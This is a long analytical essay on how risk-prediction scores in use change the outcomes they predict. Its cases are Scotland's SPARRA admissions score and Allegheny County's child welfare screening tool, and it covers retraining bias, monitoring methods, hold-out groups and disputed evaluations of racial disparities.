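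The comparison probably favors version 4 somewhat. Its developers trained it to predict admissions or deaths, the outcome used in the test, while version 3 predicts only admissions. The test also doesn't credit version 3 for admissions that GPs prevented after seeing a high score. Version 4's training data already reflected these interventions, so it could adapt to them. Nobody knows how much of the difference between the versions these two advantages explain.

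Another test by the team suggests that a score like this doesn't need frequent retraining. They trained a model on data from before May 2014 and used it unchanged at five later dates, the last in May 2017. Its accuracy did not decline significantly as long as they recalculated people's scores from up-to-date records.

### How the old score affects the new one

Suppose a drug raises the risk of admission. Version 3 gives high scores to people who take it, and GPs respond by stopping the drug. The records then show that these patients were taking the drug when they were scored but mostly stayed out of the hospital. A model trained on these records will underestimate the drug's danger. If it replaces version 3, GPs lose the warning that kept those patients safe. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to explain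 "naive updating", which means fitting a new model to the latest data and replacing the old one with it.

Version 3 of SPARRA estimates a person's risk under ordinary care, because earlier versions covered less than 30% of the population and had little influence on its training data. Version 4 instead estimates the risk that remains after GPs have seen version 3's score and perhaps acted on it. GPs need the risk under ordinary care when they decide whom to help. Version 4's estimates also no longer apply once GPs stop seeing version 3.

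Ideally, GPs would look at version 3, act on it, and then check version 4 for the remaining risk. Liley and colleagues consider this impractical and propose showing GPs whichever score is higher. If version 3 gives someone 40 and version 4 gives 24, the GP sees 40. In the team's tests, taking the higher score slightly reduced the AUROC and worsened calibration.

The proposal is easy to implement and continues to protect the patients whom version 3 was protecting. But it only corrects scores that are too low. If a risk factor has become less dangerous since 2012, version 3 still gives it the old weight, and the GP may spend limited time on people who don't need it. Version 5 would have the same problem, because its training data would reflect what GPs did after seeing the combined score.

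It is also unclear how big the problem is, because without a record of how GPs responded to the scores, we can't tell from the data how many admissions version 3 prevented. If GPs rarely look at the scores, version 3 has changed few outcomes and version 4 may be nearly unbiased. Vallejos Group, which helped to develop version 4, writes that the new version will soon replace version 3 across Scotland. The group's project page does not mention a combined score.

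### The mathematics of performativity

Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the general problem a name and a formal definition in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution. Training looks for the model settings, written θ, that give the smallest expected loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. If people act on the predictions, the data instead come from a distribution D(θ) that depends on which model is in use. The expected loss of a deployed model, called its performative risk, is then

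$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}[\ell(Z; \theta)]$$

Here Z is one case, with its features and outcome, and ℓ is the loss. The settings θ appear twice because the model both makes the predictions and influences the outcomes. Retraining takes the data produced under the current model and finds the best settings for those data:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}[\ell(Z; \theta)]$$

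A model is performatively stable if retraining gives the same model back. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower PR(θ) once deployed. A stable model may not be optimal because retraining treats the data as fixed, even though deploying the next model will change the data again.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, each has a 40% risk of some event without treatment, and treatment halves that risk. Doctors treat 80% of patients who score at least 30% and none who score lower. The first model correctly gives everyone a score of 40%, so doctors treat 800 patients, and 160 of them have the event. Another 80 events occur among the 200 untreated patients. The total is 240 events, or 24%, so the model looks badly calibrated even though it correctly predicted the risk without treatment.

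| Model | Score | Patients treated | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 800 | 240 |
| Retrained once | 24% | 0 | 400 |
| Retrained twice | 40% | 800 | 240 |

The retrained model gives everyone a score of 24%, which matches its training data. But 24% is below the treatment threshold, so treatment stops and the event rate returns to 40%. With further retraining, the score keeps alternating between 40% and 24%. No score is stable, because any score of 30% or more leads to an event rate of 24% and any lower score leads to a rate of 40%.

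The result is different if doctors respond more gradually, treating a share of patients equal to twice the score, so 80% at a score of 40% and 48% at a score of 24%. A score s then leads to an event rate of h(s) = 0.4 − 0.4s. Repeated retraining gives scores of 40%, 24%, 30.4% and 27.8%, eventually settling at about 28.6%. That final score is perfectly calibrated, but it isn't the best one by either of two reasonable standards.

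| Score shown | Patients treated | Events | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (the risk without treatment) | 800 | 240 | 0.208 |
| 33.3% (performatively optimal) | 667 | 267 | 0.200 |
| 28.6% (stable) | 571 | 286 | 0.204 |

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and no event as 0. It is lowest for a score of 33.3%, even though only 26.7% of patients then have the event. A higher score leads to more treatment, which makes events rarer and easier to predict. The original score has the largest error, but it also leads to the fewest events and the most treatment. A hospital would have to decide how much to spend on preventing an event, which is why Liley and colleagues define the goal as having as few events as possible within a fixed budget for interventions. They show with a counterexample that a stable score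 does not always achieve this.

They also worked out when retraining settles. In their model, a higher score always leads to more intervention, so h slopes downward and there is exactly one stable score. If the slope there is −1 or steeper, retraining does not reach that score and ends up alternating between two values. In the example above, the slope is −0.4, so retraining settles. The result assumes that each model fits its training data perfectly, so better statistics alone won't remove the problem. It also assumes that nothing else changes between rounds and that developers ignore older data. Liley and colleagues also show that a better fitting method can look worse after deployment, which might lead a hospital to reject a real improvement.

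Alternating scores are probably not an urgent worry for SPARRA, given how long version 3 stayed in use. But a single naive update is enough to cause the harm shown in the table.

### When a harmful prediction comes true

In these examples, a successful score looks inaccurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a 2025 journal article by Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues, describes the reverse case, in which a prediction harms patients but remains accurate because the harm makes it come true.

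Suppose 1,000 cancer patients all get radiotherapy. Half have fast-growing tumors, and 60% of them die within two years. The other half have slow-growing tumors, and 35% of them die in that time. Without radiotherapy, 80% of the patients with fast-growing tumors would die within two years. A hospital introduces a model that correctly predicts the 60% and 35% risks. Its doctors decide that treatment is futile for anyone with a predicted risk above 50%, so they withhold radiotherapy from those patients to spare them the side effects.

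| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, fast-growing tumors | 300 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| Deaths, slow-growing tumors | 175 of 500 | 175 of 500 |
| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The decision causes 100 deaths, and the AUROC goes up because more of the patients with high scores now die. A hospital that monitors only the AUROC would conclude that the model works better than expected.

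Calibration does show that something has changed, since the model predicted a 60% death rate and 80% of these patients died. But the hospital may well conclude that the model's predictions were too low and retrain it. The new model predicts 80%, doctors keep withholding radiotherapy, and 80% of these patients still die. This model is stable in Perdomo's sense and perfectly calibrated. An evaluator who looks only at its predictions and outcomes at this point will find nothing wrong.

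Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model with good calibration both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because it has not changed the outcomes. If a score is meant to lead doctors to prevent bad outcomes, stable calibration may mean that nobody is using the score or that what doctors do in response has no effect, though developers often present it as a sign of success.

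### Monitoring only untreated patients

Checking the predictions only against untreated patients can mislead, even though treatment hasn't altered those patients' outcomes. Feng and colleagues explain why when they introduce their monitoring method.

Suppose a model correctly estimates a 40% risk for 500 patients and a 10% risk for another 500. Doctors treat half of the high-risk patients in the first year. By the second year they trust the model more and treat 90% of them. They treat none of the low-risk patients in either year.

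| Untreated patients only | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 250 | 50 |
| Low-risk patients | 500 | 500 |
| Events | 150 (20%) | 70 (13%) |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.61 |

The AUROC falls by 0.10 although neither the model nor the patients have changed. An evaluator who investigated the drop would be looking for a fault that doesn't exist. The event rates for untreated patients at each risk level are the same in both years, 40% and 10%. Feng and colleagues therefore monitor whether patients with the same score keep having the same event rate, rather than an average over all untreated patients.

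This works under either of two conditions. The first is that treated and untreated patients with the same score f(X) would have fared alike without treatment. Formally, the untreated outcome Y(0) is independent of the treatment decision A given f(X). The method can also account for other recorded features, but it fails if doctors use information that isn't in the record. For example, half of the patients scored at 40% might look unwell and have a risk of 60%, while the others have a risk of 20%. If doctors treat the ones who look unwell, the untreated patients have an event rate of 20%, and the model seems to overestimate their risk by a factor of two.

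The other condition allows this kind of selection if its effect stays constant. In the example, the untreated patients' event rate is 20 percentage points below the correct 40%. An evaluator can't use this rate to judge the level of risk but can still use it to detect a change. However, if new doctors are worse at spotting who looks unwell, the gap shrinks, and the evaluator mistakes the change in staff for a rise in risk.

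### The cumulative-sum chart

To decide when a change is too large to be chance, Feng and colleagues use a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, a tool from industrial quality control. It adds up small differences between predictions and outcomes until they cross a limit. A simple textbook version for detecting risks that are higher than predicted is

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + Y_t - p_t - k)$$

Here Y is 1 if patient t has the event and 0 otherwise, p is the predicted risk, and k is a small allowance that keeps random variation from building up. Suppose every patient's predicted risk is 40% and k is 0.05. Each event adds 0.55 to the total, and each patient without an event subtracts 0.45. If the predictions are right, the total tends to fall back to zero. If the true risk rises to 50%, the total grows by about 5 for every 100 patients, so a chart with a limit of 10 would raise an alarm after roughly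 200 patients.

Feng and colleagues' version can also detect changes that affect only some patients, such as those with high scores. In the logistic regression form, it replaces Y − p with (Y − p̂)Z, where Z contains the model's prediction and any other features of interest. The estimated risk p̂ comes only from earlier patients, because the model's initial accuracy is often unknown and the chart has to estimate it along the way. The alarm comes at the time

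$$\hat{T} = \inf\{t : C(t) > h(t)\}$$

which is the first time the chart exceeds its limit h(t). To set the limit, a computer simulates many charts for a system that has not changed. The researchers choose an acceptable chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, such as 5%, and the limit follows from the simulations.

The guarantee on false alarms depends on having the right formula for how the features relate to the risk. If the model keeps changing, developers must also use different patients for retraining and for monitoring. The chart needs untreated patients too, because their outcomes can show that high scores are wrong. If doctors trust the model so much that they treat almost everyone with a high score, few such patients remain, and detection may take much longer.

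The researchers tested the chart on the surgical nausea calculator. The chart raised its alarm during the pandemic when they left the calculator unchanged, but a continually retrained version of the calculator adapted and stayed well calibrated.

This doesn't contradict the warning about retraining, because the two papers involve different predictions. Feng and colleagues focus on models that predict what would happen without extra treatment. Naive updating fits a model to whatever happened after doctors responded, which causes the bias. Distinguishing these outcomes requires a record of who got treatment. A hospital knows which surgical patients received a preventive drug, but Scotland's health service can't identify every patient whom a GP helped because of a SPARRA score, so this method would be hard to use there.

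### Choosing what to monitor

Even with good treatment records, an evaluator has to decide which kind of error should trigger an alarm. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) examines this choice for a model that predicts whether a patient will return to the hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, the doctor either books a follow-up appointment within five days or discharges the patient without one.

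The ordinary PPV falls if these appointments help. The researchers instead define a causal PPV, the share of flagged patients who would return under a specified treatment. For discharge without follow-up, this is

$$\Pr(Y(0) = 1 \mid \hat{y}(X, 0) = 1)$$

where ŷ(X, 0) = 1 means that the model predicts a return without follow-up. In the invented hospital, where nurses prevented half of the flagged events, the ordinary PPV fell from 30% to 15% while the causal PPV stayed at 30%.

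The researchers then compare three standards. The simplest is to keep the average causal PPV, and the equivalent figure for negative predictions, above a set level. This is easy to explain but can miss serious problems in small groups. If the PPV starts at 50% for everyone and drops to 20% for a tenth of flagged patients, the average falls only to 47%. A stricter standard sets a minimum for each group, such as patients of a certain age. Developers need more data to choose these minimums, and running many tests makes false alarms more likely unless each test is stricter. The strictest standard is that no patient's predicted risk may be more extreme than the true risk by more than a small margin. This can detect problems sooner, but an alarm may concern only a tiny group, or a fault that was there from the start.

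The data can come from ordinary practice or from randomly assigning some patients to follow-up and others to none. Randomization removes the doctor's judgment from the comparison, so untreated patients are no longer systematically different from treated ones. But it means denying follow-up to some patients whose doctors would have booked it. Some biases don't involve treatment. For example, emergency doctors may be more likely to readmit a patient the model flagged, which would make the prediction come true without any change in the patient's health.

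### Hold-out groups

Both monitoring methods above depend on knowing which patients got treatment. A hold-out group avoids that requirement by leaving some patients without scores, though their doctors can still offer the same treatments as before. Developers can train the next version on data from this group, and evaluators can compare these patients' outcomes with everyone else's to see whether the score helps.

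The residents who already have no SPARRA score can't serve as a hold-out group. The team excluded many people from the version 4 data, mostly because they had no version 3 score. Among excluded people who were alive at the start of the year, 3.4% were admitted or died, compared with 8.9% of those included. Many of the excluded people had little contact with the health service, so their outcomes are a poor guide to those of the patients for whom GPs need a score. A hold-out group has to be a random sample of people who would otherwise get a score.

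The right size for the hold-out group depends on its purpose. Suppose 9% of people without scores have an event, and the score reduces this to 8%. By a standard calculation, comparing a hold-out group of about 6,400 people with several million others would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But GPs probably act on only a small share of scores, so the average effect could be much smaller. Detecting a reduction of 0.1 percentage points would take a hold-out group of well over 600,000 people.

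A larger holdout group makes the retrained model more accurate but leaves more people without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Optimal sizing of a holdout set for safe predictive model updating* (2022). In a simplified version with a million people, suppose that each person held out has 0.01 more admissions on average, and that a model trained on n people makes errors that cause 4/n extra admissions for each person who gets a score.

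| People held out | Extra admissions among them | Extra admissions from model errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | 796 | 846 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 196 | 396 |
| 80,000 | 800 | 46 | 846 |

The best hold-out size is about 20,000 people, or 2% of the population. With a population of four million, it would rise to about 40,000, or 1%, because more people would benefit from a better model. These numbers are invented, and a real team would have to estimate both harms before it had the hold-out data needed to measure them.

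The ethical objection is that a doctor should use all available information to help the patient in front of them. A random hold-out group denies some patients a useful score, usually without their consent. Asking for consent would make the sample less representative, since volunteers differ from other patients. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) reply that avoiding hold-out groups also harms patients. Without a hold-out group, developers must either leave an aging model in place or retrain it on biased data, and the resulting errors can affect everyone. They also discuss holding out whole hospitals or areas so that patients in the same place get the same care, although this could create differences between places.

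Chislett and colleagues think a hold-out group could be acceptable for SPARRA because the predicted event is usually not imminent, the score is only a small part of a GP's decision, and any harm from withholding it is likely to be minimal. But if patients lose almost nothing without a score, the score prevents few admissions, and its influence on the training data is probably small. A hold-out group is most needed when the score has a large effect, which is also when withholding it does the most harm. They acknowledge this tension and conclude that the decision has to depend on the setting.

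Chislett and colleagues reject a hold-out group for the Epic Sepsis Model as a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent, because patients could die of a missed infection. They assume that an accurate score benefits patients, and they see no reason to use one that doesn't. Yet the MetroHealth trial, the best evidence that the alert helps anyone, depended on hiding it for some patients. MetroHealth ran the trial before its staff relied on the alert, when nobody knew whether it would help. Many hospitals still don't know whether the scores they have used for years help patients, so the ethical objection often assumes a benefit that nobody has shown.

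## The Allegheny child welfare score

Since August 2016, hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have used a risk score called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports about children to investigate. The county prepared for evaluation better than most users of such software. It has records from before the launch, and it began looking for outside evaluators in December 2015, according to its Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). But no record shows which children were in danger, so evaluators mostly rely on removals from home, which depend partly on which families the agency investigates.

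### What the tool predicts and what workers see

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate reports of physical or sexual abuse. For reports of neglect, truancy, parents' drug use and similar problems, which make up about four-fifths of the total, the county can choose, and the tool helps with that choice. (For short, "neglect reports" below means all of this second group.)

The developers built the first version of the tool from nearly 77,000 reports from 2010 to 2014, with 800 pieces of information about each, according to a research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The information comes from child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioral health and birth records. The model estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years, and converts it into a score from 1 to 20. Each step covers 5% of the children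 in the developers' test data, so a 20 puts a child in the top 5% but doesn't mean removal is likely. Fewer than half of the children with a 20 are removed from home, according to *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by Marissa Gerchick and colleagues at the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group.

The worker sees one result for the whole household, based on the child with the highest score:

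- If the highest score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives there, the screen shows a "high-risk" label and the default is to investigate.
- If no score is above 12 and all the children are at least 7, the screen shows a "low-risk" label and the default is not to investigate.
- In all other cases, the worker sees the number and there is no default.

Supervisors can override either default. In the tool's early days, they overrode about a quarter of the defaults to investigate, according to the county's review. The review also describes interviews in which workers did not know what information went into the score. Some reran the tool with slightly different details to try to find out.

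### Versions and changes

*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) gives most of the tool's history in an appendix. The last two rows below come from the ACLU audit.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | Version 1 starts, with one model for removals and one for further reports to the hotline |
| November 2016 | First update |
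| November 2018 | Version 2 starts, using a different type of regression, predicting only removals, and adding the high-risk and low-risk labels |
| July 2019 | The model gets new data and new weights |
| October 2019 | The low-risk default expands from scores up to 10 and children over 11 to scores up to 12 and children over 6 |
| July 2021 | The weights in use differ slightly from the published version 2 |
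| By 2023 | Version 3 is in use |

The county dropped the model that predicted further reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. For example, neighbors can call the hotline repeatedly about a family whose children are safe.

The version numbers are not a reliable guide to these changes, so a researcher who matched data by version number could easily mix up two models. The ACLU's auditors had to make up the name "V2.1" for the model they received in 2021. The county's 2024 review labels scores from July 2019 to December 2020 as version 3, although the auditors understood that version 2.1 was in use in early 2021. Perhaps the county recalculated old scores with the newer model.

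### Why removals are a poor measure of danger

Hotline decisions create selective labels, because the agency is much less likely to discover danger in a family it doesn't investigate. Suppose the hotline receives neglect reports about 2,000 children, and a score with no predictive value rates half of them high and half low. In each half, 100 children are in serious danger. When the agency investigates a family, it always discovers any such danger and removes the child. Children whose families it doesn't investigate stay at home.

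| | Children investigated | Children in danger | Removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool, high score | 500 of 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Before the tool, low score | 500 of 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
| With the tool, high score | 800 of 1,000 | 100 | 80 |
| With the tool, low score | 200 of 1,000 | 100 | 20 |

If an evaluator calculates scores for the old reports, the AUROC is 0.5, as it should be for a worthless score. Once workers follow the score, the AUROC rises to 0.66 because they investigate more of the high-scoring reports and so find more of the danger there. This kind of performativity makes a prediction come true. The investigation rates in the example are realistic. From late 2019 to 2020, workers in Allegheny County investigated 82% of neglect cases in the high-risk group and 19% in the low-risk group.

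The same problem can affect training data collected before any tool existed. If an agency has investigated one neighborhood twice as often as another that is equally dangerous, it will have roughly twice as many removals on record there. A model trained on those records will give higher scores to the first neighborhood.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's data show how strongly removals depend on the first decision. They calculated scores for neglect cases from January 2015 to July 2016, when no worker could see a score, and counted removals within 180 days.

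| Score group | Removals among investigated children | Removals among other children |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk label | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| Low | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Medium | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| High | 8.9% | 2.7% |
| High-risk label | 12.4% | 7.1% |

In every group, removal was more common among investigated children, by a factor of about 11 in the first row and less than 2 in the last. Workers may have used what callers told them to pick out the children in most danger, or investigators may have found grounds for removal in families that would otherwise have managed. Both probably happened to some extent, but these figures don't show how much each contributed.

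### Ways to correct for selective labels

One remedy is to check the scores against an outcome recorded outside the agency, such as hospital treatment for injuries. A hospital records a broken arm whether or not a hotline worker sent an investigator. Using hospital records assumes that parents in different groups are equally likely to take an injured child to the hospital, and that doctors record the injuries in the same way. It also assumes that injuries are a reasonable sign of the danger the score is meant to predict, although much neglect never causes an injury. If an investigation prevents an injury, a correct high score will look wrong.

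Another repair uses the differences between strict and lenient workers. Suppose each call goes to whichever worker is free. A strict worker investigates 60 of every 100 reports, and five of the 100 children are later taken from home. A lenient worker investigates 40 of every 100, and four children are later taken. The strict worker's 20 extra investigations led to one extra removal, so the removal rate for these borderline children is about 5%. This calculation assumes that both workers get similar calls, that the strict worker would investigate every family the lenient one would, and that the choice of worker affects the child only through the decision to investigate. It also gives no information about families that even the strictest worker would not investigate. Regression discontinuity, which compares families just above and just below the cutoff of 18, is similarly limited to families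 near the cutoff.

The third repair is to calculate bounds, rather than a single estimate, for the removal rate if workers had investigated every case in the high-risk group. Before the tool, this group had 6,904 cases. Workers investigated 3,505, of which about 433 ended in removal, and did not investigate 3,399, of which about 240 did. If an investigation never prevents a removal, the rate would have been at least 9.7%, the rate for the whole group. Without another assumption, the upper bound is 56%, because every child who was not investigated might have been removed, and that range is too wide to be useful. If those children were on average no more at risk than the investigated ones, the upper bound falls to 12.4%.

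The same calculation for the low group gives 1.5% to 3.6%. The two ranges don't overlap, so under these assumptions the score distinguishes children with different chances of removal. But the second and third repairs still treat removal as the outcome, so they can't show whether the agency removed the right children.

### When the tool showed the wrong scores

The first version of the tool showed some workers the wrong scores because live database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, such as parts of a family's history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this accident to study whether workers follow a faulty score. An ethics board would probably not approve an experiment that showed workers wrong scores on purpose.

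The researchers compared decisions from January 2015 to July 2016 with decisions from August 2016 to December 2017. After they excluded reports that the county had to investigate, reports about families already under investigation and reports without a score, 11,802 reports remained. For each one, they recalculated the score the tool should have given. At the time, investigation was the default for a removal score of 18 or more, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Most of the scores shown were equal or close to the correct ones, but some differed enough to change the default.

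Workers did respond to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, but chose different kinds. Among reports with a correct removal score of at least 18, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

They also often did not follow scores that were wrong. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the others. Even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low, they investigated high-risk families about as often as when it was right. Among the investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators later opened cases for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

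Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the families flagged for mandatory investigation because of the fault, compared with 66% of all families flagged this way. Some of the wrongly flagged families would have been investigated anyway, since a correct score of 17 is also high. For scores below the top group, there was no clear sign that workers corrected overestimates.

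These results don't necessarily mean that workers recognized the errors. They had heard the call, and they could still look up the correct history in the county's data system. A worker who relied partly on this information would investigate a family with a long history more often than one without, regardless of the score shown. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that these workers had learned to make decisions before the tool existed, so newer staff may be less able to work without it.

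More recent evidence also suggests that workers often rely on their own judgment over the score. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analyzed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored scores in the middle of the range and rarely changed a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with a score, they cited the algorithm's reliance on old data and its lack of context. Such workers are a good safeguard against a faulty score, but they also limit how much an accurate one can help.

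The workers' corrections hid the fault from evaluators. The overall investigation rate stayed the same, and the share of investigations that led to a new case for services rose from 18% to 21%. Anyone monitoring those two figures would have thought the tool was working well. The fault becomes obvious only when someone compares the inputs the tool used at the time with the values in the records. That comparison takes little work, but it requires the system to have saved its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have noticed the fault if the screen had shown the inputs as well as the score.

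### The commissioned evaluations

The county hired Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford University to evaluate the tool's effects. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) defined two measures of accuracy, the share of investigated children for whom the agency took further action and the share of other children with no new report within two months. Both depend on what the agency and callers do, so selective labels affect them too.

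The 2023 evaluation compared 31,379 neglect cases from before the tool with 20,114 from October 2019 to October 2020. A case is one child in one report, or in several reports close together. The evaluators adjusted for age, race, risk group, family history and the pandemic. They also examined abuse reports, which the county must always investigate, so the score plays no direct part in them.

| Adjusted results | Before the tool | With the tool |
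|---|---|---|
| Neglect cases investigated | 46.6% | 48.3% |
| Neglect cases investigated, high-risk label | 55.8% | 77.2% |
| Neglect cases investigated, low-risk label | 33.0% | 25.5% |
| Services after a neglect investigation | 40.0% | 32.0% |
| Services after an abuse investigation | 20.4% | 16.6% |
| Removal within 180 days of a neglect investigation | 8.0% | 5.3% |
| Removal within 180 days of an abuse investigation | 4.4% | 2.9% |

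The tool and the policies around it clearly changed whom workers investigated, but their effect on what happened after an investigation is much less certain. Removals fell by a third after neglect investigations, but also by a third after abuse investigations, where nobody used the score. If some outside change reduced all removals by the same proportion, the tool accounts for none of the decline. If it reduced them by the same number of percentage points, the tool might account for 1.2 points of the 2.7-point decline after neglect investigations. The data don't show which assumption is right.

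More than three years separated the two periods, and the pandemic began during the second. In March 2019, the county also changed what happened when an investigation reached its 60th day, from automatically opening a case to automatically not opening one. The evaluators excluded investigations that long, but they could not remove the effect of every outside change.

The best evidence for the tool is that, among children whom workers left alone, the share with a new report within 180 days that led to services fell from 6.5% to 3.8%, while the equivalent figure after abuse reports barely moved. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince conclude that the tool and its policies together brought modest improvements without making children less safe. That seems fair, as long as the tool isn't given all the credit. They write that randomizing reports was not possible, although a county in Colorado did it with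 a similar tool.

The county's own summary misreports some of the evaluation's results. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) reports that removals after neglect investigations fell significantly in every risk group, and that the fall after abuse reports was not significant, with a p-value of 0.801. But in the evaluation it summarizes, the fall after neglect investigations was not significant in the two lowest risk groups. The p-value of 0.801 comes from a table of raw averages, in which removals after abuse reports rose slightly, from 4.2% to 4.3%, and does not apply to the adjusted fall of a third.

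### Did the tool reduce racial disparities?

The county's summary also states that the tool eliminated 32% of the gap between Black and white children in investigations, but the evaluation's raw figures suggest that the gap widened.

| Neglect cases investigated | White children | Black children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, before the tool | 42.2% | 49.0% | 6.7 |
| Raw, with the tool | 43.2% | 56.6% | 13.5 |
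| Adjusted, before the tool | 44.1% | 49.1% | 5.0 |
| Adjusted, with the tool | 47.1% | 50.5% | 3.4 |

The raw gap doubled while the adjusted gap shrank, though the shrinkage was not statistically significant. The main reason for the disagreement is probably that the adjusted figures compare children in the same risk group. They show whether workers treat Black and white children with similar scores alike. They leave out any disparity that arises because Black children get higher scores in the first place. If those scores reflect greater danger, the adjustment is appropriate. If they reflect closer attention from the agency in the past, it hides part of the problem. (Some of the raw increase may have other causes, such as a new policy of investigating most reports about families with open cases.)

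The size of the gap also depends on which children are counted. The county reports that the gap in removals disappeared, but this refers to adjusted rates among investigated children. Among all children with neglect reports, investigated or not, the unadjusted removal rates were 5.9% for Black children and 3.8% for white children before the tool, and 4.5% and 3.2% with it. That gap narrowed from 2.1 percentage points to 1.2.

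In GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that the tool's recommendations were more racially disparate than the workers' decisions. The county objected that its own analysis used different data and processing steps, and sent the researchers a new dataset that marked families with open cases, which the first had not. The researchers repeated the work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022) and reached the same overall conclusion.

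In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026), Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan instead found that the tool reduced racial disparities. They measured how the gap changed after the launch for reports with scores, then subtracted the change for reports the tool did not affect. This assumes that both gaps would have changed by the same amount without the tool. In the 2023 draft, the gap in investigations among the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 points to 1.8, according to the county's review. The county calls the study independent, but Vaithianathan led the team that developed the tool and Putnam-Hornstein was a member.

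The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Suppose workers without the tool investigate Black children 10 points more often than white children, the tool's recommendations alone would produce a gap of 12, and workers who see the score but sometimes override it produce a gap of 6. Cheng's comparison would show that workers reduced the tool's disparity from 12 to 6, and Rittenhouse's would show that the tool reduced the workers' disparity from 10 to 6. De-Arteaga and colleagues, using only the first 17 months, found no significant effect in either direction.

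A smaller racial gap is also not necessarily good news for families. NCCPR (2019), an advocacy group that opposes unnecessary removals, pointed out that the gap in open cases narrowed in the first evaluation because more white families had them. The 2023 evaluation shows the same pattern for investigations, where adjusted rates rose for both groups but faster for white children. Rates of services and removals fell for both groups. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince acknowledge that nobody knows the true rates of neglect in either group, so a narrower gap could mean fairer treatment or more neglected children being missed.

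The Colorado trial is stronger evidence that such a tool can help, because researchers randomized access to the score. In *Better Together?* (2025), Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills found that access to it reduced the racial gap in investigations among low-risk children. They also measured hospital injuries, and the county's review reports that the racial gap in these fell by 56%. But Colorado's families, workers and policies differ from Allegheny's, and Grimon and Mills say future work should test whether the result holds elsewhere.

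### The ACLU audit and the tool today

Gerchick and colleagues examined the tool's design, using data much like version 2's training data and the weights in use in 2021. They object that the household score, which is the highest score of any child in the home, makes children "risky by association". In their example, a report concerns a 5-year-old with a score of 5, but the family is labelled high risk because a 15-year-old in the same home has a score of 18. Under this policy, 33% of Black households were high risk, compared with 20% of other households. The county says staff had to assess every child in a report long before the tool existed, which explains why all the children get scores but not why the worker should see only the highest.

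The auditors also criticize the use of jail and behavioral health records, because police and public services have more contact with some communities than others. The county replies that workers already had access to such records and had to review the relevant ones, but could not make sense of them all in the time available. The auditors add that parents can never escape some of the inputs. HRDAG (2023), the data analysis group that worked on the audit, quotes the audit's warning that these inputs cast "permanent suspicion" on families, including those of parents with disabilities. The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when they published. The county's 2024 review of research does not discuss the audit.

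The most basic criticism is that the tool helps cause the child removals used to judge it. The county answers that no investigator or caseworker sees the score, so it can't affect a decision to remove a child. But the score could still affect removals indirectly, because it influences which families are investigated. The claim that investigators don't see the score is also hard to reconcile with the evaluation's account of 2016, when the county adopted a policy under which workers who accepted a report kept the case for investigation.

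The tool was still in use in September 2026. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". An older version of the page called it the likelihood of "future involvement in child welfare", and the 2024 review specifies removal by a judge. The current page gives no version number, so readers can't tell whether the county has changed the model or only its description. If the model still predicts removals, the new wording is misleading, because a removal is the agency's response to suspected harm. The 2024 review, published eight years after the launch, lists measuring the tool's effect on child safety as a future task for the county.

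## Wisconsin's school dropout warnings

High school graduation is easier to study than danger to a child, because schools record whether each student graduates, whether or not a system flagged them. For about ten years, starting in the 2013-14 school year, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) estimated students' chances of graduating on time. The state did not set up a trial, so evaluators had no comparable group of students whose schools didn't get the scores.

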